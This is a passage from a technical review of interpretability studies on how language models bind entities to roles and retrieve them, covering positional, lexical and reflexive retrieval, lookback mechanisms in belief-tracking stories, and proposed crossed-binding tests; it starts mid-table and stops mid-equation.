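| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 48% |

The benchmark paper attributes the lower scores to the difficulty of inferring rows and columns that the file does not mark, but it does not separate row errors from column errors.

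Layout also affects larger systems. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (October 2026) tested whether Qwen, MiniMax and GPT models could find mistakes in a table that would affect the answer to a question. Presenting the same contents in a wide layout lowered their success by 16.2, 9.6 and 7.9 points respectively. The models also missed more mistakes near the beginning of a table than near the end. This difference shrank but did not disappear when they worked as agents that write code.

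## Retrieving one of three items named in the same clause

A model that reads "Mary put the toy in the kitchen" can be asked for any of the three items: who put the toy there, what Mary put there, or where she put it. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger point out in *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities* that in an earlier study of stories about beliefs, the questions were always about the last item and the stories never had more than two clauses. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, the same researchers ask for each item in turn, in texts with up to 20 clauses, and find that a model retrieves an item differently depending on its place in the clause.

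Gur-Arieh and colleagues built ten tasks. In nine of them, every clause has three items, as in "John fills a cup with beer" and "Mary performed pop music on the guitar". The tenth, about objects in boxes, has two items per clause. Each question about a three-item clause names two of the items and asks for the third, as in "What did Mary put in the kitchen?" The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on the music and box tasks, and two of the smaller models on all ten. They report that accuracy stayed above 98 percent as they added clauses, so the experiments mainly show how models reach right answers.

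### Three routes to the answer

Suppose a text first states that John put the medicine in the office, and then that Mary put the toy in the kitchen. A model could find what Mary put in the kitchen in three ways:

- Positional retrieval uses the clause's place in the text. The model works out that the question is about clause 2 and takes the object from there, which ordering IDs would make possible.
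- Lexical retrieval uses the items in the question. The model searches for an object whose activations carry information about Mary or the kitchen.
- Reflexive retrieval uses a direct pointer to the answer. The model obtains a label that identifies "toy" itself, then searches the text for the item that matches it.

Positional retrieval seems to depend on the order of the clauses rather than the order of the items. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* tested this with texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", in which Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. After a question about someone in Carol's position, the activations were closer to the average for second facts than to the average for third facts in at least 96 percent of cases in each of the three models tested.

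### Why the answer's place in the clause matters

Because attention only reaches back to earlier tokens, the model can add information about Mary to the activations at "kitchen", but not the other way round. A question that mentions Mary can then lead straight to "kitchen", but the same search fails when the question is who put the toy in the kitchen. The reflexive route gets around this in four steps:

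1. As the model processes "kitchen" in the text, it copies a pointer to "Mary" into the activations there.
2. When "kitchen" occurs again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer from the earlier "kitchen".
3. The model moves the pointer to the last token of the prompt.
4. From there, it searches for the item that matches the pointer, finds "Mary" and copies the name.

Lexical retrieval therefore needs an item from the question that comes before the answer in the clause, and reflexive retrieval needs one that comes after it:

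| Answer | Items before it | Items after it | Routes other than position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | none | toy, kitchen | reflexive |
| toy | Mary | kitchen | lexical and reflexive |
| kitchen | Mary, toy | none | lexical |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked the extra step in Gemma-2-2B by blocking attention. They used the box task, where each clause has only a first and a last item. When the answer was the first item, they blocked the question's item from attending to its earlier mention and the token after that mention. Blocking this attention in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6 percent. When the answer was the last item, they blocked the question's item from attending to any item in the text, in all layers, and the model still got 90 percent right. This makes sense if lexical retrieval takes its search term from the question itself.

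The pattern seems to follow word order rather than the items' roles. In "John fills a cup with beer", the container comes before its contents, but in "Mary placed the serum in a vial" it comes after them. Both models that did all ten tasks relied more on reflexive retrieval for the first item and on lexical retrieval for the last, whatever those items were.

### A pair of texts that separates the routes

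In an ordinary text, all three routes lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers paired each original text with a counterfactual one that rearranges its items. Their simplest example has two items per clause:

| | Original text | Counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
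| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on both texts and copied the residual stream at the last token of the counterfactual prompt into the original run. The model then had to finish answering using the original text, and each route predicts a different result:

- The counterfactual question is about clause 2, so positional retrieval gives "jam", from clause 2 of the original.
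- That question names Ann, so lexical retrieval gives "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original.
- Its answer is "pie", so a reflexive pointer leads to "pie", which is in clause 3 of the original.
- If the copied activations have no effect, the model still answers "tea".

In Gemma-2-2B, the last token carried this information in layers 16 to 18. With 20 clauses of three items each, the model mostly followed position when the copied activations pointed to a clause near the beginning or end of the text. For clauses in the middle, position determined only about 20 percent of the answers. Reflexive retrieval made up for the weaker positional signal when the question asked for the first item in a clause, and lexical retrieval did when it asked for the last. Both contributed when it asked for the middle item. Many answers that fitted none of the routes came from clauses close to the one that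 position predicted.

The same pattern appeared in all nine models, and it persisted in two of them when the researchers varied the wording from clause to clause. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B with ten clauses about people filling containers with liquids. They copied activations in both directions between paired texts. Position predicted both answers for only 24 percent of the pairs, but it predicted 90 percent of the answers among texts that asked about the first three clauses or the last one.

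### Combining the three routes in one equation

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote an equation for how the routes combine. Let P, L and R be the numbers of the clauses that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval lead to. In the example above, these are 2, 1 and 3. The score of the item in clause i is:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex(L) · [i = L] + w_ref(R) · [i = R]

N is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on clause P, so neighbouring clauses also gain some score. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive terms therefore raise the score of one clause each, which researchers call a one-hot distribution. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The width of the bell curve depends on P and on the number of clauses, n:

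σ = α(P/n)² + β(P/n) + γ

The researchers fitted α, β, γ and all the weights to data. The fitted curve was narrow for early clauses, widened towards the middle and narrowed again near the end.

A model can be accurate even when its positional signal is vague, as an example with invented weights shows. Suppose the answer is in clause 10 of 20, the positional bell curve has a height of 3 and a σ of 2, and the lexical weight is 4. The right clause then gets a probability of 25 percent from position alone, 74 percent from lexical retrieval alone, and 95 percent from both together. In a test on the real model, the researchers made position agree with whichever other route was stronger, and the model consistently gave the answer the two shared.

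The routes can also strengthen each other when they lead to different but nearby clauses. If position leads to clause 10 and lexical retrieval to clause 11, the invented weights give clause 11 a probability of 92 percent. If lexical retrieval leads to clause 18 instead, clause 18 gets only 41 percent. The researchers saw a similar effect in the real model. They also found that reflexive retrieval weakened lexical retrieval when the two led to nearby clauses, an effect the equation has no term for.

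### How well the equation fits

The researchers fitted and tested the equation using Gemma-2-2B on the music task. A text with 20 clauses has 8,000 combinations of P, L and R. For each combination, they ran 150 interventions and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the equation to 70 percent of the combinations, separately for each possible position of the answer in its clause, and used half of the rest for the final test.

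Their similarity score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A score of 1 means the predicted and actual probabilities are identical.

| Version | Answer is first item | Answer is middle item | Answer is last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
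| Bell curve for position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full equation averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for a version that assumes the model always picks the clause at position P. That version scores lower than spreading the probability equally, because it gives every other clause a probability of zero. Much of the gap comes from treating position as exact, since replacing the exact position with a bell curve raises the average to 0.76 without the other two routes.

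The answer's position has a clearer effect. For the first item, adding only a lexical term to the bell curve leaves the score at 0.69, while adding only a reflexive term raises it to 0.94. For the last item, the reflexive term adds almost nothing, while the lexical term raises the score from 0.74 to 0.92. For the middle item, each term helps. This pattern is expected with left-to-right attention.

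Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on the music task but depended more on position. Without the reflexive term, its score for the first item fell only from 0.94 to 0.86.

These scores describe averages over many runs, so they don't show how often the equation would predict a single answer. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each place in the clause, so the equation describes the effect of place without explaining it.

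### Testing whether the pointer is just the answer

The reflexive results could have a simpler explanation. In the pair of texts above, "pie" is both the item the pointer leads to and the answer to the counterfactual question. If the model had already worked out that answer, copying the activations would copy "pie" itself, with no pointer involved.

To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual text so that its answer was missing from the original. For example, Ann might love cod in the counterfactual text when the original doesn't mention cod. If the copied activations contained the answer, the model should output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would match nothing in the original text. They ran this test on questions about the first item in a clause, where reflexive retrieval is strongest.

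Copying the activations at the usual layer did not make Gemma-2-2B give the missing answer, but copying them one layer later did, so the first failure was not due to a rule against answering with words that are not in the text. The second result also shows that the model turns the pointer into an answer between these two layers.

In a second test, the answer was in the original text, but the researchers blocked the last token from attending to it. The model again failed to give the answer when they copied activations at the earlier layer, but gave it when they copied them at the later one. In other tests, the item needed by a pointer or a lexical search was missing. The model then relied on position instead and often chose a neighbouring clause.

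In the example with the pie, the pointer comes from clause 2 of one text and retrieves "pie" from clause 3 of another, so it must depend on which word it points to. Binding IDs, as Feng and Steinhardt describe them, depend only on the pair's place in the order. Both accounts may be right for different texts, because Feng and Steinhardt's main tests used only two or three pairs, and position is reliable with so few.

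Lee and colleagues found that individual attention heads also combine order with content. In these heads' queries and keys, the part that matched the item in the question had about nine or ten dimensions, more than the part that matched order. Swapping both parts between two boxes moved most of a head's attention from the correct box to the other, but swapping either part alone did not.

### Adding text between the clauses

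Items in ordinary writing are usually farther apart than in these tasks. To test longer texts, Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted neutral sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between the clauses. They used 1,000 of these sentences and put as many as 500 tokens between consecutive clauses.

Gemma-2-2B's mix of routes hardly changed when filler made the text ten times as long. With more filler, lexical retrieval weakened and the model relied slightly more on position, but its positional information also became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no usable positional information about the first half of the clauses, except for the first one. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

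This test used the box task, so it does not show whether filler affects the three items of a clause differently. The filler also contained no people or objects that the model could confuse with the right answer, whereas the extra text in a real document would. When the researchers padded texts with fewer clauses to the length of a 20-clause text, the number of clauses still influenced the mix of routes more than length did.

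### What distinct items leave untested

Each item in these tasks occurs in only one clause. In "What did Mary put in the kitchen?", either "Mary" or "kitchen" is enough to identify the clause, so the model never has to combine them. The tasks therefore test groups of three items, but not the crossed three-argument relations in which Ann and Bob each have a cup and a box, and tea and milk each occur twice.

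The equation makes the same simplification, because it has a single lexical term for both items in the question. If the question is what Ann's cup contains, "Ann" and "cup" each match two clauses. The equation would need a lexical term for each item, and only the clause about Ann's cup would gain from both terms.

Reflexive retrieval would also have difficulty finding whose cup holds tea. The model has to use "cup" and "tea" to get a pointer to the owner, but each word is mentioned twice, and one mention would carry a pointer to Ann and the other a pointer to Bob. The model would first have to find the mention of "tea" that also carries information about a cup.

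The tasks also make it easy to choose the right role, since "who", "what" and "where" questions usually have different types of answer. A model is therefore unlikely to find the right clause but answer "kitchen" instead of "toy". The equation cannot represent this mistake, because it compares only items that fill the requested role, one from each clause.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* tested a harder case, in which both items in a fact are people, as in "Alice loves Bob." It averaged the models' activations after questions about each combination of fact and role. These averages accounted for 82 percent of the variation between questions in Qwen2.5-7B, 65 percent in Gemma-3-4B and 70 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. The models therefore seem to represent which role a question asks for, at least when there are two roles.

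Repeated items may cause more trouble for some models than for others. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the counterfactual test on 22 models and 29 tasks. Thirteen of the models encode position the same way in every layer, and all thirteen used positional retrieval more than either of the other two routes. The other nine, like many newer models, vary their position encoding between layers, and they relied most on lexical or reflexive retrieval. Positional retrieval accounted for 65 percent of the answers that followed one of the three routes in Qwen2.5-72B, the highest share, and 22 percent in the smallest Gemma 4 model, the lowest.

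To isolate the cause, Enouen and Galhotra compared small models trained with the same settings. Removing position encoding from the layers that can attend to the whole text halved the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones. Models with this design were better at finding several relevant items in a long text but worse at telling similar search terms apart. A crossed text would test that weakness more strictly because its competing clauses contain exactly the same words.

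## Tracking which character put what in which object

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a large language model answers questions about a character, a container and its contents. They looked for the activations that link the three items and the layers at which the model uses those activations. *Mixing Mechanisms* later extended this study of belief stories.

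### Two characters and two containers

Prakash and colleagues built a dataset called CausalToM, where "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think or know. In one story, Bob and Carla are working in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to answer a question such as "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?"

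The prompt also gives rules for answering. A character has a belief about a container only if they filled it or could see someone else fill it. Otherwise the model should answer "unknown". The story therefore allows four questions:

| Character in the question | About the bottle | About the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | beer | unknown |
| Carla | unknown | coffee |

Other stories state who can see whom. If Bob can see Carla's actions but she cannot see his, the answer about Bob and the cup becomes "coffee", and the other three answers stay the same.

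The stories draw on 103 names, 21 objects and 23 kinds of contents. Prakash and colleagues needed a new dataset partly because most existing ones were too hard for the models. An experimenter could also rarely change one detail of an existing story and keep the rest coherent. For example, if a flood began when someone opened a gate, the story no longer makes sense with the gate closed.

Only three of the 15 models they tested scored above 80 percent both with and without statements about visibility. The table shows these three and two smaller models:

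| Model | Without visibility statements | With visibility statements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72% | 31% |

Most of the experiments use Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each experiment uses 80 samples that the model answered correctly. Because the model is 95 percent accurate, this selection excludes few questions, but it means the experiments cannot explain the model's errors.

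### How a lookback works

Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern of computation several times and called it a lookback. It has four steps:

1. The model computes a reference at one token, such as an ordering ID at "Bob".
2. Attention copies the reference to a later token that holds something the model may need. This copy is the address, and the information beside it is the payload.
3. Attention copies the same reference to an even later token, such as the last one in the prompt. This copy is the pointer.
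4. An attention head at that last token computes its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. The matching address attracts its attention, and the head copies the payload.

The two copies in the model work much like the halves of a numbered cloakroom ticket, one on the coat and the other in the owner's pocket. As with binding vectors, the copies can differ as long as the attention head can match them.

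A lookback suits a model that processes a story before the question, because the model can attach addresses to any information the question might require.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that CodeLlama-13B also does much of the tracking only when it reaches the question. Their texts describe objects being moved between seven boxes and end with a sentence about one box. At the last token, probes could tell with almost 90 percent accuracy whether an object was in that box, where guessing gives about 50 percent. Probes for which box each object was in were less than 30 percent accurate, where guessing gives about 12 percent. The model had gathered the contents of the one box but had not built a full record of all seven.

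### From "Carla" to "coffee"

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues propose that Llama-3-70B-Instruct finds the answer as follows:

| Layers | Token | Information in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | names and containers in the story | ordering IDs: 1 for Bob and the bottle, 2 for Carla and the cup |
| 33–38 | drinks in the story | the IDs of the character and the container, and the drink's own ordering ID |
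| 34–52 | last token of the prompt | the ordering ID of the right drink |
| from 56 | last token of the prompt | the word "coffee" |

Two lookbacks connect these stages. In the binding lookback, the IDs of Carla and the cup are the pointer. They reach the last token by about layer 34, through the words "Carla" and "cup" in the question, and match the address at "coffee". The payload is the drink's ID. In the answer lookback, between layers 52 and 56, this ID is the pointer back to the same token, where the payload is the word "coffee".

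Prakash and colleagues tested each stage with interchange interventions. For each intervention, they first worked out which answer their account predicted, then measured how often the model gave that answer.

#### The names and containers

To test the earliest stage, the researchers paired the original story with one in which Carla fills the cup first, Bob fills the bottle second, and both drinks are new. They copied the activations at the names and containers from this second story onto the same words in the original run. "Carla" and "cup" then had ID 1 instead of 2.

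This swap alone should not change the answer. The model copies the new IDs to both the drinks and the question, so the pointer still matches the address at "coffee". As predicted, the swap did not reliably change the answer.

The researchers then repeated the swap while holding the activations at the drinks fixed. "Coffee" kept its old address, but the question about Carla and the cup produced a pointer with ID 1, which matches the address at "beer". The answer switched to "beer" when they made the swap in layers 20 to 34. The difference between the two results is good evidence that a single reference supplies both the address and the pointer.

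#### The drinks

The next experiment changes the labels at the drinks and leaves the question alone. The second story has the same characters, containers and drinks, but its two sentences are in reverse order. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at "beer" onto "beer" and those at "coffee" onto "coffee":

| Word | IDs of character, container and drink before | IDs after |
|---|---|---|
| beer | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
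| coffee | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |

The swap leaves both words in place. A question about Carla and the cup still produces a pointer with ID 2 for both the character and the object, but that pointer now leads to "beer". The model gave this answer most consistently when the researchers made the swap in layers 33 to 38.

#### An answer from neither run

The last token provides the most surprising result. A pair of texts like this one separates the drink's ordering ID from the word:

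| | Original text | Counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Bob, bottle, beer | Carla, cup, tea |
| Second sentence | Carla, cup, coffee | Bob, bottle, water |
| Question | Carla and the cup | Carla and the cup |
| Answer | coffee | tea |

Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token of the counterfactual prompt into the original run. When they did this at layer 56 or later, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activations there already contained the word. When they did it at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is not the answer to either prompt. Those activations must have contained a reference to the first drink, which the model then looked up in the original text.

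The result also suggests positional retrieval, because a lexical search for Carla or the cup would have led to "coffee". This is consistent with *Mixing Mechanisms*, which reports that position becomes less reliable in the middle, since a two-sentence story has no middle.

But with only two drinks, "the first drink" is also "the other drink". Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) discuss this problem in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. In one of their stories, a food truck moves after Alice has driven away, and the question is where she would look for it. They were able to redirect attention heads from one location to the other, but they note that with two candidates, a pointer is hard to distinguish from a bias in the heads' queries. They recommend using at least three candidates, or stories in which two characters have different stored values.

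Prakash and colleagues ran their experiments with three characters, three containers and three drinks in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. This is a stricter test of the pointer because the account predicts a specific one of the two possible wrong answers. They found the same binding and answer lookbacks.

#### Narrowing the swap to a subspace

Copying a whole activation transfers everything in it, so Prakash and colleagues also looked for the few directions that matter. They collected activations from 500 samples, used singular value decomposition to find their main directions, and trained a mask to select some of them. With P as the projection onto the selected directions, the new activation is:

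h_new = P h_counterfactual + (I − P) h_original

In the experiment at the last token, swapping only these directions worked as well as swapping the whole activation. The mask was trained to produce the predicted answer, so its success on the training pairs would be weak evidence, but another 80 samples were kept for validation.

### When one character can see another

If a story states that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model has to combine this with what Carla did. Prakash and colleagues propose that it does so through a visibility lookback. The model computes a visibility ID at the sentence that states who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another moves to the question as a pointer. When the two match, the model retrieves information about Carla.

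To test this, the researchers used pairs of stories that differ in whether the character in the question can see the other one. They copied activations from the story with visibility into the story without it, and checked whether "unknown" changed to the right drink:

| Activations copied | Layers in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentence | 10 to 23 |
| Question and answer tokens | after 31 |
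| Both | after 10 |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither change worked alone. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch, because copying one set of activations replaces the address or the pointer but not both. A simpler possibility is that several heads copy the information from the visibility sentence to the question over these layers. Each place would then hold only part of it for a while, and swapping one place would also fail. The result is therefore consistent with a lookback but could occur without one.

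The payload is even less certain. Prakash and colleagues prevented the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, then restored its attention one layer at a time. Blocking attention to either the story sentence about the observed character or the other visibility sentence made the model's response to the intervention less reliable. Some of this loss continued past layer 15, when the second visibility sentence should already have received the characters' ordering IDs. They suggest the payload is the observed character's ordering ID, but call this speculation.

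With two characters, at least three different payloads would lead from a question about Bob and the cup to "coffee":

- Carla's ordering ID, which leads to the drink she poured
- the ordering ID of the drink itself
- a signal that Bob can see what happened, after which the model looks up the contents of the cup without using Carla at all

Stories with a third character could test whether the signal specifies whom Bob can see. If Bob can see Carla but not Dan, a general signal that Bob can see would produce wrong answers about Dan's container. Prakash and colleagues tried three-character stories, but none of the three best models solved them consistently when visibility mattered, so the team ran no interventions on those stories. The models may have failed because their signal is too coarse for three characters, or because the stories were longer and had more statements about who can see whom.

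### Other models and more natural stories

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct responded the same way to these interventions, although Prakash and colleagues swapped only whole activations in these models. The lookbacks are therefore not specific to one model or family. But all three models are among the few that solve the task, so the results don't show what happens in models that often fail.

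The researchers also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, an existing dataset of more varied stories about true and false beliefs, but could repeat only some of their experiments. In one example, the right answer is "almond milk" and the story also mentions oat milk. They copied activations at the last token into this story from an unrelated one whose answer was "thrilling plot", the first of its two states. Copying them in layers 33 to 51 changed the answer to "oat milk", and copying them after layer 59 changed it to "thrilling plot". These layer ranges are close to those found with CausalToM.

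The visibility results were similar. Changing only the visibility sentence worked up to layer 17, changing only the question worked after layer 26, and changing both worked throughout.

However, the directions that carry the drink's ordering ID in CausalToM differed considerably from those for the corresponding ID in BigToM. The model seems to follow the same steps in both datasets but encode the IDs differently. A probe trained on restaurant stories might therefore miss the same kind of information in another text. Similarly, Dai and colleagues' matrices for entity and relation indices transferred only partly between domains.

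The encoding can also stay the same when the wording changes. Tang and colleagues compared statements such as "the peach is in Box 1" with instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1". CodeLlama-13B mostly used different attention heads for the two in the early steps, but it passed the order of the object to the last token in the same subspace. Their texts contain seven boxes, more entities than CausalToM has, but each fact has only two roles.

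### Whether the stories need a three-way link

CausalToM's stories have three roles (character, container and drink), but no question requires the model to link all three. Each character fills one container and each drink occurs once, so if Bob fills a bottle with beer, either Bob or the bottle is enough to identify the beer. The model needs the character and the container together only to decide whether to answer "unknown".

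Pairwise links are enough even for that decision. Suppose a drink gets one point if the text links it to the character in the question, and one if the text links it to the container:

| Question | Points for beer | Points for coffee | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and the bottle | 2 | 0 | beer |
| Bob and the cup | 1 | 1 | unknown |
| Carla and the bottle | 1 | 1 | unknown |
| Carla and the cup | 0 | 2 | coffee |

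A model could name the drink with two points and answer "unknown" if there isn't one.

Statements about who can see whom can make the character less important for answering a question. When Bob can see Carla but she cannot see him, a model can answer three of the four questions correctly from the container alone.

This limits what the main experiments can show. They used questions with a known answer and moved the character's and container's IDs together, so the results would have been the same if the drinks carried only the container's ID.

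Experiments in the appendices separate the two IDs, starting from a question whose answer is "unknown", such as one about Bob and the cup. When Prakash and colleagues changed only the ID of the character in the question, or only the ID of the container, the model named a drink instead. The model therefore compares the character with the container rather than looking at only one of them.

But these experiments don't show that the model uses the pair to find the drink. It could instead check whether Bob and the cup have the same number and, if so, look up the drink by the cup alone. This procedure gives the same drink as the binding lookback after any of these changes.

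The algorithm that Prakash and colleagues publish compares the pair of IDs in the question with the pair at each drink, and returns the drink whose pair matches. For Bob and the cup the pair is (1, 2), while beer has (1, 1) and coffee has (2, 2). The algorithm has no instruction for a question that matches neither drink, and does not include the answer "unknown".

An attention head can also attend to a drink when only one of the two IDs matches. Each drink here matches one ID, so a head that weights both IDs equally would split its attention evenly between "beer" and "coffee". Some further step must turn that tie into "unknown", and the study does not identify that step.

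It is also unclear whether the model numbers characters, containers and drinks separately or gives each sentence a single event ID. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind and all belong to the first event, so both schemes predict the same results. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* gives some reason to prefer event IDs, since it found that models locate a person by the fact the person belongs to. With event IDs, the model would answer "unknown" when the character and the container come from different events.

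The experiments with three characters show that the lookbacks work with more entities, but they leave these questions open. Each character still has their own container and drink, so either the character or the container alone identifies the drink.

### Two characters who act on the same object

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses stories in which the object alone does not identify the answer. In one, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints the same cup red. Carol sees Anna paint it but does not see Ben do so, and the model has to complete a sentence about what colour Carol thinks the cup is. The text links the cup to both colours, so the model has to use the painter to choose between them.

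When the researchers changed which painter Carol sees, the answer switched to the other colour in 99 percent of 200 cases in Qwen2.5-7B and 99.5 percent in Mistral-7B. They also varied the order of the painters, because a model that always named the last colour would otherwise be right whenever Carol sees the last painter. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B got 87 percent right overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol sees came first or last. The 7B models' accuracy did not depend on order in this way.

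Pairwise links are enough even here, because each painter uses only one colour. Once the model has inferred that Carol saw Anna, the link between Anna and blue gives the answer. Steele and colleagues changed the text in this experiment, not the activations, and did not identify the components that derive the colour from what Carol saw.

### A crossed version of the stories

To require all three roles, each character would have to fill both containers, and the same drinks would have to recur. Suppose Bob fills a bottle and a cup and leaves the room. Carla, who did not see him do it, empties them and fills them again. The table gives two possible sets of drinks:

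| Belief | With four drinks | With two drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Bob about the bottle | beer | beer |
| Bob about the cup | coffee | coffee |
| Carla about the bottle | tea | coffee |
| Carla about the cup | milk | beer |

The version with four drinks would show whether the model uses both IDs to choose a drink. If it does, it should answer "beer" when asked about Bob and the bottle. Changing only the character's ID in the question should change the answer to "tea", changing only the container's ID should give "coffee", and changing both should give "milk". A model that looks up drinks by container alone could not produce this pattern, because it could not tell Bob's bottle from Carla's.

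Adding up pairwise links works with four drinks, because only the right drink is linked to both items in the question, but it fails with two, as in the tea-and-milk text. With two drinks, changing either ID should switch the answer from "beer" to "coffee", and changing both should switch it back. A model that answers the four-drink questions well but does no better than chance with two drinks probably depends on pairwise links.

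The order of the sentences should vary as well. If Carla fills the cup before the bottle in half the stories, an event's position no longer predicts which container it involves. Researchers should also examine the model's wrong answers instead of discarding them. With four drinks, answering "tea" to the question about Bob and the bottle would mean that the model found the right container but the wrong character.

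In this story, a model might favour Carla's drinks because they are also the real contents of the containers. Giving Bob and Carla each their own bottle and cup would avoid this.

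## Two statements that share one object word

A fully crossed text can be as short as two sentences. Bogdan and Lindsey tested language models on texts such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." These sentences state four facts:

| | Prepares | Consumes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | food | drinks |
| Bob | drinks | food |

Each person and each verb goes with both objects, so links between pairs of words cannot give the answer. The same is true of the tea-and-milk text, but that text has a separate drink word for every statement, whereas "food" and "drinks" occur only once each here and each belongs to two statements.

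Simple labels fail completely on such a text. Suppose a model adds a label to each object word for every person and verb in its sentence:

labels at "food" = Alice + prepares + Bob + consumes

labels at "drinks" = Bob + prepares + Alice + consumes

The two sums are identical, so a model that relied only on them would have to guess. To do better, it has to either record at "food" that Alice goes with "prepares" and Bob with "consumes", or store one of the two facts at another token.

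### The same facts in three forms

Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 100 such texts and asked about all four facts in each, for a total of 400 prompts. They began the model's reply with words such as "Alice is the one who prepares" and recorded the next token, so the model could not reason in writing first. They ran each prompt once and discarded replies that continued with anything other than one of the two objects. Every model they included named one of the objects in at least 79 percent of prompts. Guessing between the two objects would give 50 percent accuracy.

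Two control conditions state the same facts in other forms:

- In the separated condition, every fact has its own sentence, such as "Alice prepares food."
- In the flipped condition, the object comes first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." The names follow "food", so the model can record at each name what that person does with it, and no token has to carry two facts.

With separate sentences, most models were almost always right. With a shared object word, Qwen3-32B, the smallest model in the test, barely did better than chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent mistakes, as did older commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, and within each family the more capable model always did better. The flipped sentences were much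 easier than the originals, although they also have two people and one object.

### Why 75 percent is not a pass

A model can get three quarters of the answers right by storing only one fact at each object word. Suppose it binds each object only to the person and verb just before it, so it records that Bob consumes food and that Alice consumes drinks. It then answers both questions about consuming correctly and guesses on both questions about preparing. The table compares this with other strategies:

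| Information the model uses | Questions about preparing | Questions about consuming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Nearest person, whatever the verb | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Nearest person and verb together | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Both facts at each word | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Bogdan and Lindsey therefore do not count scores of up to 75 percent as evidence of success. Scores for each question are more informative than the average, because a model that always links an object to the nearest person would look as if it were guessing if judged by its average alone. One of their four questions was consistently harder than the others.

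A model could score above 75 percent without storing two bindings at one word. If it encodes only that Bob consumes food, it could infer that the other person prepares it, since both people appear in every sentence. The test does not rule this out, though it would take an extra step of reasoning before the first token of the answer.

### Testing newer models

Bogdan and Lindsey tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were recent at the time, but nobody seems to have published results for their successors. Researchers can no longer run the same test on new Claude models through the public interface because, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject requests in which the user has written the start of the reply.

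A researcher could instead ask for a one-word answer, but would also have to prevent the model from reasoning first. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can switch off reasoning in Claude Opus 5, except at the highest effort settings, but not in Opus 5.5. Nor can they switch it off in Claude Fable 5.2. Either of those last two models might restate the sentence before answering, so a correct answer would not show that it can bind two facts at one word.

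### Looking for two entities at one token

Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether a single token can hold information about two entities. They built 10,000 texts that each describe eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as calm, honest or ambitious. For example, one character collects smooth stones from riverbeds and holds them during meetings. The researchers took the activations at the end of every sentence from layer 45 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers.

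The model might represent "calm" in one direction for the current character and in another for the previous character, but an ordinary probe would look for it in the same direction everywhere. The researchers therefore designed a multi-slot probe, which trains several classifiers for the same traits and learns which to use for each character at each token. They call each classifier's way of representing the traits a slot.

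For an activation h, slot k computes a score for every trait, and a router for character e decides how much weight each slot gets:

zₖ = Wₖᵀ h

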